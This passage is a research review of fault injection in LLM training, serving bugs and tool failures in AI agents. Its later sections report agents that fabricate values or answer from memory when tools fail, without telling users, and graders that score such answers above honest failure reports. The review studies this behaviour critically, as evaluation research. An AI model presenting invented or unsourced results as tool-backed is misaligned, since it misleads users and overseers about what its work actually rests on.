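The gate-level campaign produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, containing some 600 million wrong values. Tung and colleagues found that 50.7 percent of these values were zeros, 48.3 percent were other finite numbers, and only 1.0 percent were infinities or NaNs. The usual safeguard in training, a check for infinities and NaNs, would therefore miss most of the corrupted values. In the field, most of the incidents at ByteDance also raised no alarm in the training software.

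Single-bit flips made up at most 40 percent of the ordinary wrong numbers from any part of the chip. Fraction bits flipped more often than exponent bits. The errors also followed patterns, such as affecting every eighth or sixteenth value in memory, because neighbouring calculations share circuitry.

An injector that flips one random bit in one number therefore cannot reproduce blocks of zeros or regular patterns of errors. It also hits exponent bits too often, since half the bits of a bfloat16 number belong to the exponent. The extra exponent flips make a model look more fragile than it is, but the lack of widespread errors makes it look more robust, so the overall bias could go either way. Tung and colleagues recommend drawing the type of corruption, the number of flipped bits and their spacing from measured frequencies for each part of the chip.

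Their own frequencies need some care too. They count wrong values rather than faults, and a single fault in the control logic can spoil 20 to 75 percent of a processing block's output, so a few such faults may account for much of the total. The output memory also started out filled with zeros. If a fault stopped a calculation from writing its result, the old zero stayed there and counted as corruption. In a real training run that memory might hold leftover numbers from an earlier calculation instead. (Whether injected faults match real ones in general is a separate question.)

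### Training on defective machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied real hardware faults rather than simulated ones, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with software that makes every healthy machine produce identical results. Any difference was therefore due to the hardware. To separate immediate errors from accumulated ones, they sometimes overwrote the defective machine's results with the healthy machine's after each part of a layer, or after each training step.

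On the worst machine, 2.9 percent of the values from the attention part of the forward pass were wrong, while on several others fewer than one in a hundred million were. Yet within a single step, the error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1 percent of the size of the true gradients.

Without the corrections, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, while the training loss (the prediction error that training minimizes) stayed nearly identical. On one machine, the weights did not drift for 450 steps and then drifted quickly. On most machines, the weights drifted at similar rates, even though the machines' errors differed greatly in frequency and size. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only set training on a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

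They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. Most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one task, the loss on one machine jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every test question wrong. The healthy machine's model scored 90.8 percent on that task, and Mistral-7B scored 56.3 percent before fine-tuning. The loss jumped similarly on two other machines earlier in training but recovered, so the timing of the error may have mattered as much as its size.

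Fifteen machines are too few to estimate how often such severe failures happen. Measuring the errors also changed them, because frequent synchronization reduced the load on the chips. One machine rarely made errors when the experimenters corrected every part of every layer, but it made them at every step when they corrected only the weights.

### Repeating the experiment thousands of times

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) ran detailed simulations of faults in parts of an NVIDIA H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then replayed patterns that the chip's own checks had missed in full training runs of two small GPT-2 models on 16 GPUs. Each of the 7,664 runs had one faulty GPU. The table shows the outcomes for the smaller model, which has 124 million parameters. "Unchanged" means that the final perplexity, a measure of how badly the model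 predicts text, was within 1 percent of the fault-free value.

| Number format | Unchanged (%) | Changed (%) | Crashed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 72 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| BF16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 67 | 6.3 | 26.9 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58 | 0.5 | 41.9 |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its final perplexities are closest together. That ranking seems to leave out the crashed runs, which have no final perplexity. FP8 comes last when the formats are ranked by the share of runs that finish unharmed. FP8's failures do have the advantage of being obvious. An engineer can restart a crashed run from a saved copy, whereas a slightly damaged model may go into use.

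The damage depended heavily on how often the fault was active. When it corrupted at most one step in a hundred, perplexity didn't measurably change. When it corrupted every step in FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, against 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5 percent of runs that finished had a perplexity of 192 or more, so an average over runs would describe neither the typical runs nor the worst ones well.

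Errors in the weight gradients did little harm in these runs, partly because the training software averages them across all GPUs. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, with no averaging, and found the backward pass much more sensitive to errors than the forward pass. Averaging over 16 GPUs divides an error by 16, which helps with a moderate error but makes little difference to one of 10¹⁹, a size that some gradients reached in the single-GPU experiments.

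### Catching a bad step and repeating it

Altenbernd and colleagues next trained LLaMA-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters for 10,000 steps each. A fault occurred on average once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. They targeted the two matrix multiplications and the bit positions where faults had done the most harm without producing many NaNs.

| Final evaluation loss | 60M | 350M | 1.3B |
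|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults, with suspicious steps repeated | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

The faulty runs ended at the point the fault-free runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps, even though the differences look small.

Their detector watches R, the typical size of the weight update in whichever part of the model is changing most. It flags a step if

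|R now − R one step ago| > μ / (α√ΔG),

where μ is the average change in R early in training, ΔG is the rise in the size of the gradients since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 0.05 and ΔG = 1, R has to jump by 20 times its usual change. If the gradients have risen by 100, a jump of twice the usual change is enough. The software then repeats the step. Detection slowed training by about 1 percent.

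The perfect recovery somewhat overstates how well repeating a step works, because the experimenters switched off the fault for the repeated step. A stuck bit could produce the same wrong answer twice. But real defects are often erratic. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one defective GPU, the loss diverged only once, so repeating a step would probably have exposed that fault.

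### Large errors and lasting damage

A fault that makes the loss jump gets an engineer's attention, but it may not be the one that does most harm. Xia and colleagues injected transient faults into one layer of two small language models during 1 percent of the training steps. Each time, they corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one component. They then measured

largest deviation = max over t of [L_fault(t) − L_clean(t)] and final deviation = L_fault(T) − L_clean(T),

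where L is the loss, t is a step after the first fault, and T is the last step. They divided both figures by the largest difference between repeated fault-free runs, so a ratio above 1 is more than they had seen by chance.

The results depended on which part of the attention mechanism was damaged. For each word, the model computes a query and compares it with the keys of other words to decide how much attention to give each one. It then adds up those words' values, which carry their content, in proportion to the attention each receives. Errors in the values caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded, while errors in the queries and keys caused small jumps but left the largest final deviations of any forward-pass errors. Because the attention proportions always add up to 1, even a huge error in a query or key can't make the output extremely large. But it can make the model attend to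 the wrong words, and training then adjusts the weights based on that misplaced attention.

In the backward pass, the location mattered much less than the size of the gradients. Take a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, whose exponent bits are 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies it by 65,536. If the software first multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, the gradient becomes 2⁻⁵, with exponent bits 01111010, and the same flip now divides it by 65,536. The software divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights, so a fault-free update is unchanged. Scaling the loss doesn't protect against the worst flip, that of the top exponent bit, because that bit is 0 in both cases.

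*TrainSDC* combines this scaling with two checks on the forward pass. The first computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. The second compares how much the signal grows through selected layers on each GPU with its growth on the others. If either check flags a possible error, the software repeats the step.

Xia and colleagues tried the combination on untrained copies of two larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault, unprotected training broke down completely, while protected training ended with a loss only about 0.0006 above normal. The protection slowed training by 1.65 percent on the Llama model and 6.76 percent on the Qwen model. The growth check missed most faults that corrupted only ten numbers, catching 17 of 48 on one model and 7 of 48 on the other. All the injected faults were transient, so these results don't show how well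 the method works when a bit stays stuck.

### Serving bugs at Anthropic

Software bugs can also corrupt a model's calculations, even when the chips work correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. The bugs were in the systems that ran the models for users, not in the trained weights.

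On August 5, 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. After a routine change on August 29 to how the company spread its traffic, the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code (the company's programming tool) during the incident had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than average.

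Another bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally gave high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. A few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their answers.

The third bug was in the step that picks the next token. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. The two sets of operations could give different results for which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.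 The error could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had first tried changes on small groups of users. It says its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first bug would have been hard to detect from a benchmark score. It misrouted 0.8 percent of requests, so even if every one of those requests had failed, the score would have dropped by at most 0.8 points. A test of 1,000 questions with 80 percent accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A benchmark that didn't go through the faulty routing would not have shown the bug at all.

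The bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so user complaints looked random. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

### Faults combined with unfamiliar inputs

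There is little direct evidence on whether computation faults do more harm when inputs are unfamiliar. A direct test would need to inject the same faults under both familiar and shifted inputs, and none of the training experiments above did this.

Unfamiliar inputs can produce near-ties between labels, as fog can, and they may also activate dormant faults. Lei and colleagues rescaled the inputs to a matrix multiplication on a defective GPU and found errors only in certain ranges of values. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and reports that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60 percent of such chips. A defective chip may pass a general test and then fail on particular training data. These findings show that whether a fault causes errors depends on the data passing through the chip, but neither study measured a model's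 accuracy after a distribution shift.

The closest result comes from Tyagi and colleagues, who tested GPT-2 models trained with faults on Wikipedia text on two other kinds of material, children's books and pronoun puzzles. Some models with almost normal perplexity were less accurate than fault-free ones on these tasks. Hidden damage from training may therefore show up mainly on unfamiliar material. The lower accuracy could also be ordinary variation, like the differences D'Amour and colleagues found between networks trained with different random seeds.

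A direct experiment on the sign classifier would need four conditions, with clear and foggy frames each run with and without the fault. The quantity of interest is

extra harm = (mistakes in fog with the fault − mistakes in fog without it) − (mistakes in clear weather with the fault − mistakes in clear weather without it).

If a flipped bit raises a model's mistakes from 200 to 230 in 10,000 clear frames and from 900 to 1,100 in 10,000 foggy ones, it adds 30 mistakes in clear frames and 200 in fog, a difference of 170. Adding the results of separate fog and bit-flip tests would predict 930 mistakes in fog with the fault, which is 170 too few.

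## What happens to an AI agent when its tools fail?

An AI agent can fail because a program outside the model fails, even if the model computes every number correctly. Suppose an airline's customer-service agent has to move a passenger to a later flight. It looks up the booking, searches for flights, checks the fare rules, charges the difference and updates the reservation. Each step is a tool call, in which the model writes a structured request, a tool carries it out, and the reply is added to the text the model reads next. A tool may time out, return an error message, or return a wrong price in the right format. The agent may then try again, use another tool, tell the passenger the system is down, or quote a price that no tool returned.

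### An injector between the agent and its tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool requests and replies. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP-Injector, a program that runs between the agent and the tool server. It appears to the agent as the server and to the server as the agent, so testers don't have to change either. It intercepts each call, reads the tool's name and arguments, draws a fault from the fault model, injects it, and logs what it did.

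| Fault | Class | What the injector does |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Content | Changes a character in about 8 percent of the words in the reply |
| Incorrect output | Content | Replaces about 35 percent of the words with random values of the same type |
| Invalid output | Content | Converts the reply to the wrong data type |
| Explicit error | Content | Returns an error message instead of a result |
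| Delayed response | Timing | Waits 30 seconds before passing on the reply |
| Silent drop | Timing | Never replies |

A tool can return a wrong or unusable reply, which is a content fault, or reply late or not at all, which is a timing fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) instead divides faults by whether the agent can read about the problem or has to infer it. An explicit error is loud, while a random price in a valid reply is quiet.

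The fault-free control runs also need to go through the injector, in case the injector itself slows the agent down or alters replies. Iannillo and colleagues compared runs without the injector to runs in which it passed everything through unchanged. The injector added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call and made no statistically significant difference to the scores.

As in other injection experiments, a fault may never become active. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, faults that disabled a particular tool fired in only 71 percent of trials, and faults that changed a tool's parameters fired in 74 percent, even though the tools came from each task's reference solution. The paper excludes trials in which no fault fired. That is reasonable for measuring a fault's effect, but it can distort comparisons between agents, because an agent that calls fewer tools has more of its trials excluded.

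### How long a fault lasts

Like hardware faults, tool faults can be permanent (lasting until someone repairs the tool), transient (affecting a single call) or intermittent (coming and going in bursts). The type of fault greatly affects what an agent can achieve.

Suppose each of the five calls in the flight change fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others. An agent that gives up at the first error finishes the task with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. If it tries each call up to three times, a step fails only when all three attempts fail, with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The agent then finishes with probability 0.992⁵, or 96 percent. If the fault is permanent, retrying doesn't help, and the agent needs another tool or has to report that it can't do the task.

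One error message often doesn't reveal which kind of fault has occurred, but a retry provides evidence. Suppose half of all faults are permanent, and a temporary one clears before the next attempt with probability 0.8. After one failed retry, the probability that the fault is permanent is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

After two failed retries it is 0.96. A couple of retries are therefore sensible, but a tenth is not. (A retry can also repeat an action that succeeded the first time if only the reply was lost, which is a separate problem.)

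When every tool call has the same fault rate, longer tasks are more likely to encounter a fault. At a rate of 0.2, the chance of at least one fault is 36 percent for a task with two calls and 89 percent for a task with ten. An agent that makes more calls than another is also exposed to more faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same random seeds for every method it compares, so that chance variation isn't mistaken for a difference in performance.

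### Succeeding on every run

Even without faults, agents can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that all k independent runs of a task succeed, whereas the older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

If an agent succeeds on each run with probability 0.9, independently, then

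pass^5 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999.

Pass@5 is the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can check all five and keep one that works. An airline whose agent handles the same request from five passengers needs every attempt to succeed, so the relevant measure is pass^5, the probability that all five do.

The figure of 0.59 assumes that every task is equally hard. If an agent always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other ten, its average success rate and its pass^5 are both 0.9. For tasks with success probabilities pᵢ, the benchmark's pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ, which is never lower than the kth power of the average pᵢ. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that, in general, conditions shared between runs, such as a common prompt or stored data, raise the rate at which all runs succeed and lower the rate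 at which at least one does. Runs can also interfere with each other. If they share a limited quota of requests, an early success may use up requests that a later run needs.

Testers should therefore estimate pass^k task by task. If c of m runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. It gives the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) applies this idea to ten runs of each of 500 tasks. For a task with nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 126/252 = 0.50. Raising the observed rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59, a method that on average overestimates pass^k because the observed rate is itself uncertain.

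The gap between pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs) and pass^3 (the share solved in all three) shows whether another attempt is likely to help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, ran each task three times. On one group of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score on both measures, so it solved each task either in all three runs or in none. On another group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the other two scored no higher than 0.111.

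### Faults that another call can clear

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated runs with reworded instructions and tool faults. It measures a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), which is the average pass^k over all tasks when testers reword the instructions with strength ε and inject faults at intensity λ. At λ = 0.2, the injector interferes with 17.5 percent of calls by returning timeouts, rate-limit errors, truncated replies, changed formats or stale data. A program then checks the final state of a simulated database, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed reservation, regardless of how the agent reached that state.

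The experiment has 1,280 episodes but only 20 tasks. Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both far behind the leading models of 2026. Each model ran every task twice at each combination of three rewording strengths, two fault levels and two agent designs, for 480 episodes per model. The other 320 episodes compared fault types. Because k is only 2, the experiment also gives little idea of how reliability falls over many runs. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would still have a pass^2 of 0.81.

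Rewording the instructions had the clearest effect. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 episodes (96.9 percent) with the original instructions and 141 (88.1 percent) with the most heavily reworded ones. GPT-4o succeeded in 142 of 160 with the same heavily reworded instructions.

The differences between fault types were much smaller. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 episodes with timeouts alone, 78 with truncated replies, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits. Even if all the episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between timeouts and rate limits about one time in five, so these results are weak evidence for Gupta's conclusion that rate limits do the most harm. The comparison of agent designs is also inconclusive. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures,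 recovered from 35 of 52.

Both designs usually recovered, as expected under this fault model. The injector decides independently for each call whether to introduce a fault, so an agent that retries usually gets a sound reply. The probability of three faulty replies in a row is about 0.5 percent.

Rabanser and colleagues also drew faults separately for each call, but tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

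| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Agreement between runs in outcome, types of action, order of actions, and use of resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept under tool faults, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and how serious the violations are |

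For the consistency of outcomes, they calculate

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of five runs that succeed. An agent that gets the same result every time scores 1, even if it always fails, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0 over many runs, but with only five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Consistency was modest for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order.

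Rabanser and colleagues measure fault robustness with the same capped ratio they use for prompt robustness, but they inject tool faults instead of rewording prompts. Each tool call has a 20 percent chance of a fault. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90 percent of the faults, so nearly all are easy to detect. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA.

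Rewording was again more damaging, at least on GAIA. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense. Several lost a good deal on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that reads a question slightly differently can start an entirely different web search. Overall, reliability improved less than accuracy, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA.

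The high fault scores may partly reflect how the injector works. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues print, the program around the tool retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. With faults injected into 20 percent of calls, the agent would see a fault on only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2 percent, of calls. In a task with ten calls, the chance of the agent seeing at least one fault would be 19 percent, compared with 89 percent without retries. In their written description, the agent does the retrying, so the actual test may have been harder than the printed code implies. They also acknowledge that their perturbations cover only some of the changes that agents face in use.

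### Faults that last for the whole task

Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on reported problems. They collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers, filtered them down to 57,240 threads, and used GPT-4o to classify the type and persistence of any failure. Two researchers checked 117 threads by hand and agreed closely with each other. The team then set the probability of each combination of fault type and persistence to its share of the 13,824 usable failure reports.

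Permanent faults make up 91.3 percent of this mix, intermittent faults 8.0 percent and transient faults 0.75 percent. Explicit errors account for 71 percent. Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress profile because it describes which faults people report rather than how often calls fail, and people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears on the next attempt.

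One study ran 25 tasks with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times without the fault injector, three times with the injector passing everything through, and three times with faults, for 1,350 runs. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 10.

The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23, but between 88 and 97 percent of the runs with faults still finished, depending on the model and framework. An engineer who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the drop in task completion.

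In 12 percent of the runs with fault injection turned on, no fault occurred, either because the agent called no tools or because it drew an intermittent fault that never became active. The score fell by 60 percent in the main comparison, which includes these runs, and by 67 percent without them. Runs with at least one fault averaged 2.72 faults, but faults after the first made no measurable difference, probably because every later call usually went wrong too.

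Agents didn't seem to recognise this. In the framework that plans several calls at a time, the agent switched to a different tool after 68 percent of faulty calls. In the other two frameworks, it stopped calling tools and wrote an answer after 44 and 49 percent of faulty calls. Iannillo and colleagues read the larger model's reasoning in the planning framework and found no case of it distinguishing a permanent fault from a temporary one. It typically guessed that its parameters were wrong and retried with a small change. In one run it called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

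The larger model showed no measurable advantage when tools failed. Each model kept some share of its fault-free score, and the estimated difference between the two shares was −0.009 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). That interval is too wide to rule out a real advantage for either model. The larger model finished 91.1 percent of its runs with faults and the smaller one 95.6 percent, but about half of that gap was also present without faults.

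### What a perfect agent could score

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with faults, while Iannillo and colleagues found that faults eliminated most of the score. The two experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A new draw for each call | Usually one fault from the first call to the last |
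| Quiet faults | At most 10 percent | About 19 percent |
| Models | 15 commercial models from three companies | Two open-weight models from one family |
| Score | Share of tasks solved, relative to fault-free runs | Quality of the answer on a scale of 0 to 10 |
| Can the agent still solve the task? | Usually | Often only from memory |

Whether a fault is permanent probably matters most, because every fault in MCP-Injector's mix targets all tools. If the injector draws a permanent fault on the first call, the same fault hits every later call to any tool, so neither retrying nor switching tools helps. About 73 percent of the draws are permanent explicit errors or permanent silent drops, and in those runs the agent never receives any data.

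No agent could come close to the 8.08 that real agents averaged without faults just by handling errors well, because most of these tasks need information that it has no way to get when the tools fail. Suppose a perfect agent reported the outage whenever no tool replied, scored 0 for those reports, and otherwise matched the 8.08 average. At least one tool replied in about 27% of cases, so its average would be 0.27 × 8.08 ≈ 2.2, which is less than the 3.23 that the real agents achieved with faults. A perfect agent could do better on tasks that it can solve without tools, such as converting units, and worse when every reply contains wrong data.

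This also limits what the experiment can show about model size. If every tool returns an error, a larger model can't retrieve tonight's exchange rate any better than a smaller one. Comparing how well models recover requires faults they can recover from, and the experiment contains almost none. Of the 1,905 faults that fired, 99.5 percent were permanent and only nine were intermittent or transient.

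A fairer comparison would give the same models the same tasks and error messages and change only the persistence of the fault. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), none of eight well-known agent benchmarks controls the type of fault, its persistence and the alternative routes to a solution. Bench2Robust, described in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), comes closer. It adds tool failures to existing benchmarks so that the agent should retry in some episodes, switch to an equivalent tool in others, and recognise in still others that no route remains.

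### Credit for reporting a failure

The perfect agent's low score in the calculation above depends on an honest report earning nothing, which happened in the MCP-Injector experiment. When a mapping tool failed, one agent said that it couldn't query the tool and offered to try another approach, and it scored 0.0 on every measure. Another agent, asked about upcoming AI conferences, answered from memory after its tools failed and scored 9.4. A third converted units without calling a tool and scored 9.3 for completing the task. The last two answers may well have been correct, but the user couldn't tell that no tool had supplied them.

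Answers without tool evidence also appeared when the tools worked. Iannillo and colleagues counted 27 such cases in 450 runs with faults and 21 in 450 runs where the injector passed everything through, so faults were not the main cause. But answers with little or no tool support earned 16 percent of the credit for fulfilling the task in the runs with faults, compared with 5 percent in the pass-through runs.

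Agents are much more likely to report a tool failure when they receive a clear signal of it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that agents assert a value their tools did not return, or invent a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. Almost all of these fabrications occur when nothing in the tool's reply indicates a failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt to name a failure state reduces the rate about tenfold. None of the nine production-framework prompts that the researchers audited included instructions for handling tool failures.

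Testers can give an agent credit for an honest report by grading the report separately from task completion. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) starts from a known failure that blocks the task and grades only whether the agent's final report matches the evidence it has. Testers can also discard runs in which the infrastructure failed, as *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does. This keeps a server failure from lowering the agent's score, but the result then applies only to periods when the tools work.

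A single success rate can rank an agent that makes up answers above one that reports failures. Suppose a fault leaves 40 of 100 tasks solvable, and agents A and B each solve 36 of them. On the other 60, A reports the failure every time, while B makes up an answer every time and the grader accepts 15 of them. B then has a success rate of 51 percent and A has 36. Scoring the two groups of tasks separately shows that both agents solve 90 percent of the solvable tasks, and that A correctly reports the failure on all of the unsolvable ones while B reports it on none.

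## Does an agent recover safely from an interrupted action or a damaged message?

Retrying a tool call can do harm if the first attempt worked and only the reply was lost. Suppose a customer-support agent updates a ticket to add a $50 refund, and no confirmation arrives. Either the ticket system never received the request, or it added the refund and the reply was lost, and the agent can't tell which from the missing confirmation alone.

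Suppose the refund went through in 70 of 100 such interruptions. If the agent always retries, 70 customers get two refunds. If it always assumes success, 30 customers get none. If it always stops, nobody gets a second refund, but 30 customers are left waiting and a person has to check all 100 tickets. A better model wouldn't help much, because the missing information is in the ticket system.

### Keys, logs and reconciliation

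An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a ticket's priority to "high" is idempotent, but adding a refund is not. Engineers can make the refund safe to repeat by attaching an idempotency key, a label that identifies the intended action, to the request. The key prevents duplicate refunds only if the ticket system stores it with the refund and ignores later requests with the same key.

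A durable action log records each action on disk before the agent takes it. Suppose the agent's software crashes around the time it issues a refund. After the restart, the log shows that the agent was about to issue the refund, but it can't show whether the refund happened, because the crash may have come just before or just after.

Reconciliation settles this by querying the ticket system for the key. If the refund is there, the software marks the action as complete. If it isn't, the software can safely resend the request with the same key. If the result is unclear, the action stays unresolved until someone investigates.

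### What each safeguard contributes

Xu (2026) tested these safeguards separately in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The tests covered ten fault classes: invalid authorization, crashes at three points, lost or delayed replies, failures to save evidence, failures to complete a log entry, pauses, replayed requests, and tampering with the evidence. Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases and replayed them, so every version of the software handled identical requests. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux, including 4,000 fault-free controls on each.

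The table shows the results for each platform. The first column of figures covers replayed requests and crashes just after an update, and the second covers only the crashes.

| Version of the software | Repeated updates | Outcome left ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

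Without reconciliation, the software never repeated an update, but it also never determined whether the interrupted update had happened. This is partly because it is designed to report any unfinished action in its log as ambiguous and not resend the request. Some other systems store each result with the request's key, so repeating the request returns the original result and removes the ambiguity without a separate query.

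Xu couldn't confirm that the original lost-reply faults had taken effect, so ran more trials with added checks. The simpler versions repeated an update in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none. They repeated every new alert and every ticket update, but never a change to a case's state, because the target first checked that the case was still in its old state. Such a check can therefore prevent some duplicates without a key.

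The full version was much slower than the simplest one. It completed 3.0 operations a second on Windows, compared with 20.6, and 41.9 on Linux, compared with 318.8. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so faults in saving the evidence left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Another safeguard, checking authorization before each action, blocked all 100 unauthorized actions with no measurable loss of speed.

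Because the faults were injected, these counts don't estimate how often agents duplicate refunds in practice. The two platforms ran the same code on the same requests, so their identical counts in all 44 planned comparisons were expected and add little independent evidence. Xu replayed recorded responses, so the trials also don't show what happens when a live model words its second request differently.

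### A separate record at the target

Xu's target system recorded every change in a different database from the agent's action log. The experiment depends on this separation because, after a crash, the agent's log might contain one unfinished entry whether the customer had received zero, one or two refunds. A tester who counted duplicates from that log would miss the errors that the crash caused.

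Checking only the target's final state can also miss duplicate operations. If an agent sets a ticket's priority to "high" twice, the final value is the same as if it had set it once. Xu therefore counted operations at the target, so some of the duplicates may have been harmless.

Comparing the two records also reveals orphaned effects, which are changes at the target that the agent's log never marks as finished. When Xu removed the action log and its related functions, all 170 relevant trials produced an orphaned effect, and the number of successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. The target still recorded no duplicates.

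Xu wrote both the software and the target, so a mistaken assumption could have affected both.

### Damaged messages between agents

Some systems divide work among several agents, for example one that gathers evidence, one that checks it and one that decides. A damaged message between them can cause a failure even if every agent works correctly on what it receives.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied message faults in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including website administration, online shopping and software repair. Their taxonomy separates the network disturbance, the fault that the receiving agent sees, and the effect on later work. These don't correspond one to one. For example, the same fixed network delay appeared as a late message in 58 percent of runs and as a timeout in 42 percent. Retries produced duplicate requests, but duplicate network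 packets never did. Injecting only network faults may therefore leave important message faults untested.

The main experiment damaged messages directly and matched each faulted run with a clean run through the same injection software. It used three workflows. In the sequential workflow, evidence passes from a worker to a verifier and then to a decision agent. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor delegates the task and checks the worker's evidence. The flat workflow is the sequential one plus a direct route from the worker to the decision agent.

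Of 15,882 runs with a fault, 80 percent failed, but some of those tasks would have failed anyway. Among tasks that succeeded in the matched run without a fault, faults caused about 97 percent to fail in the sequential and hierarchical workflows, and 37 to 62 percent in the flat one, depending on the model.

About a fifth of the failures with complete records were silent, meaning the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76 percent when part of a message's content was missing, and zero when the evidence never arrived. In one run, a message lost three required pieces of evidence but was still readable, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the grading required the answer to rest on delivered evidence. The failure rates therefore partly reflect how strict that rule is.

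### When a lost message can be replaced

The table shows how often one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, succeeded at website administration tasks when a message was lost at each of three stages. It includes only tasks that succeeded in the clean run.

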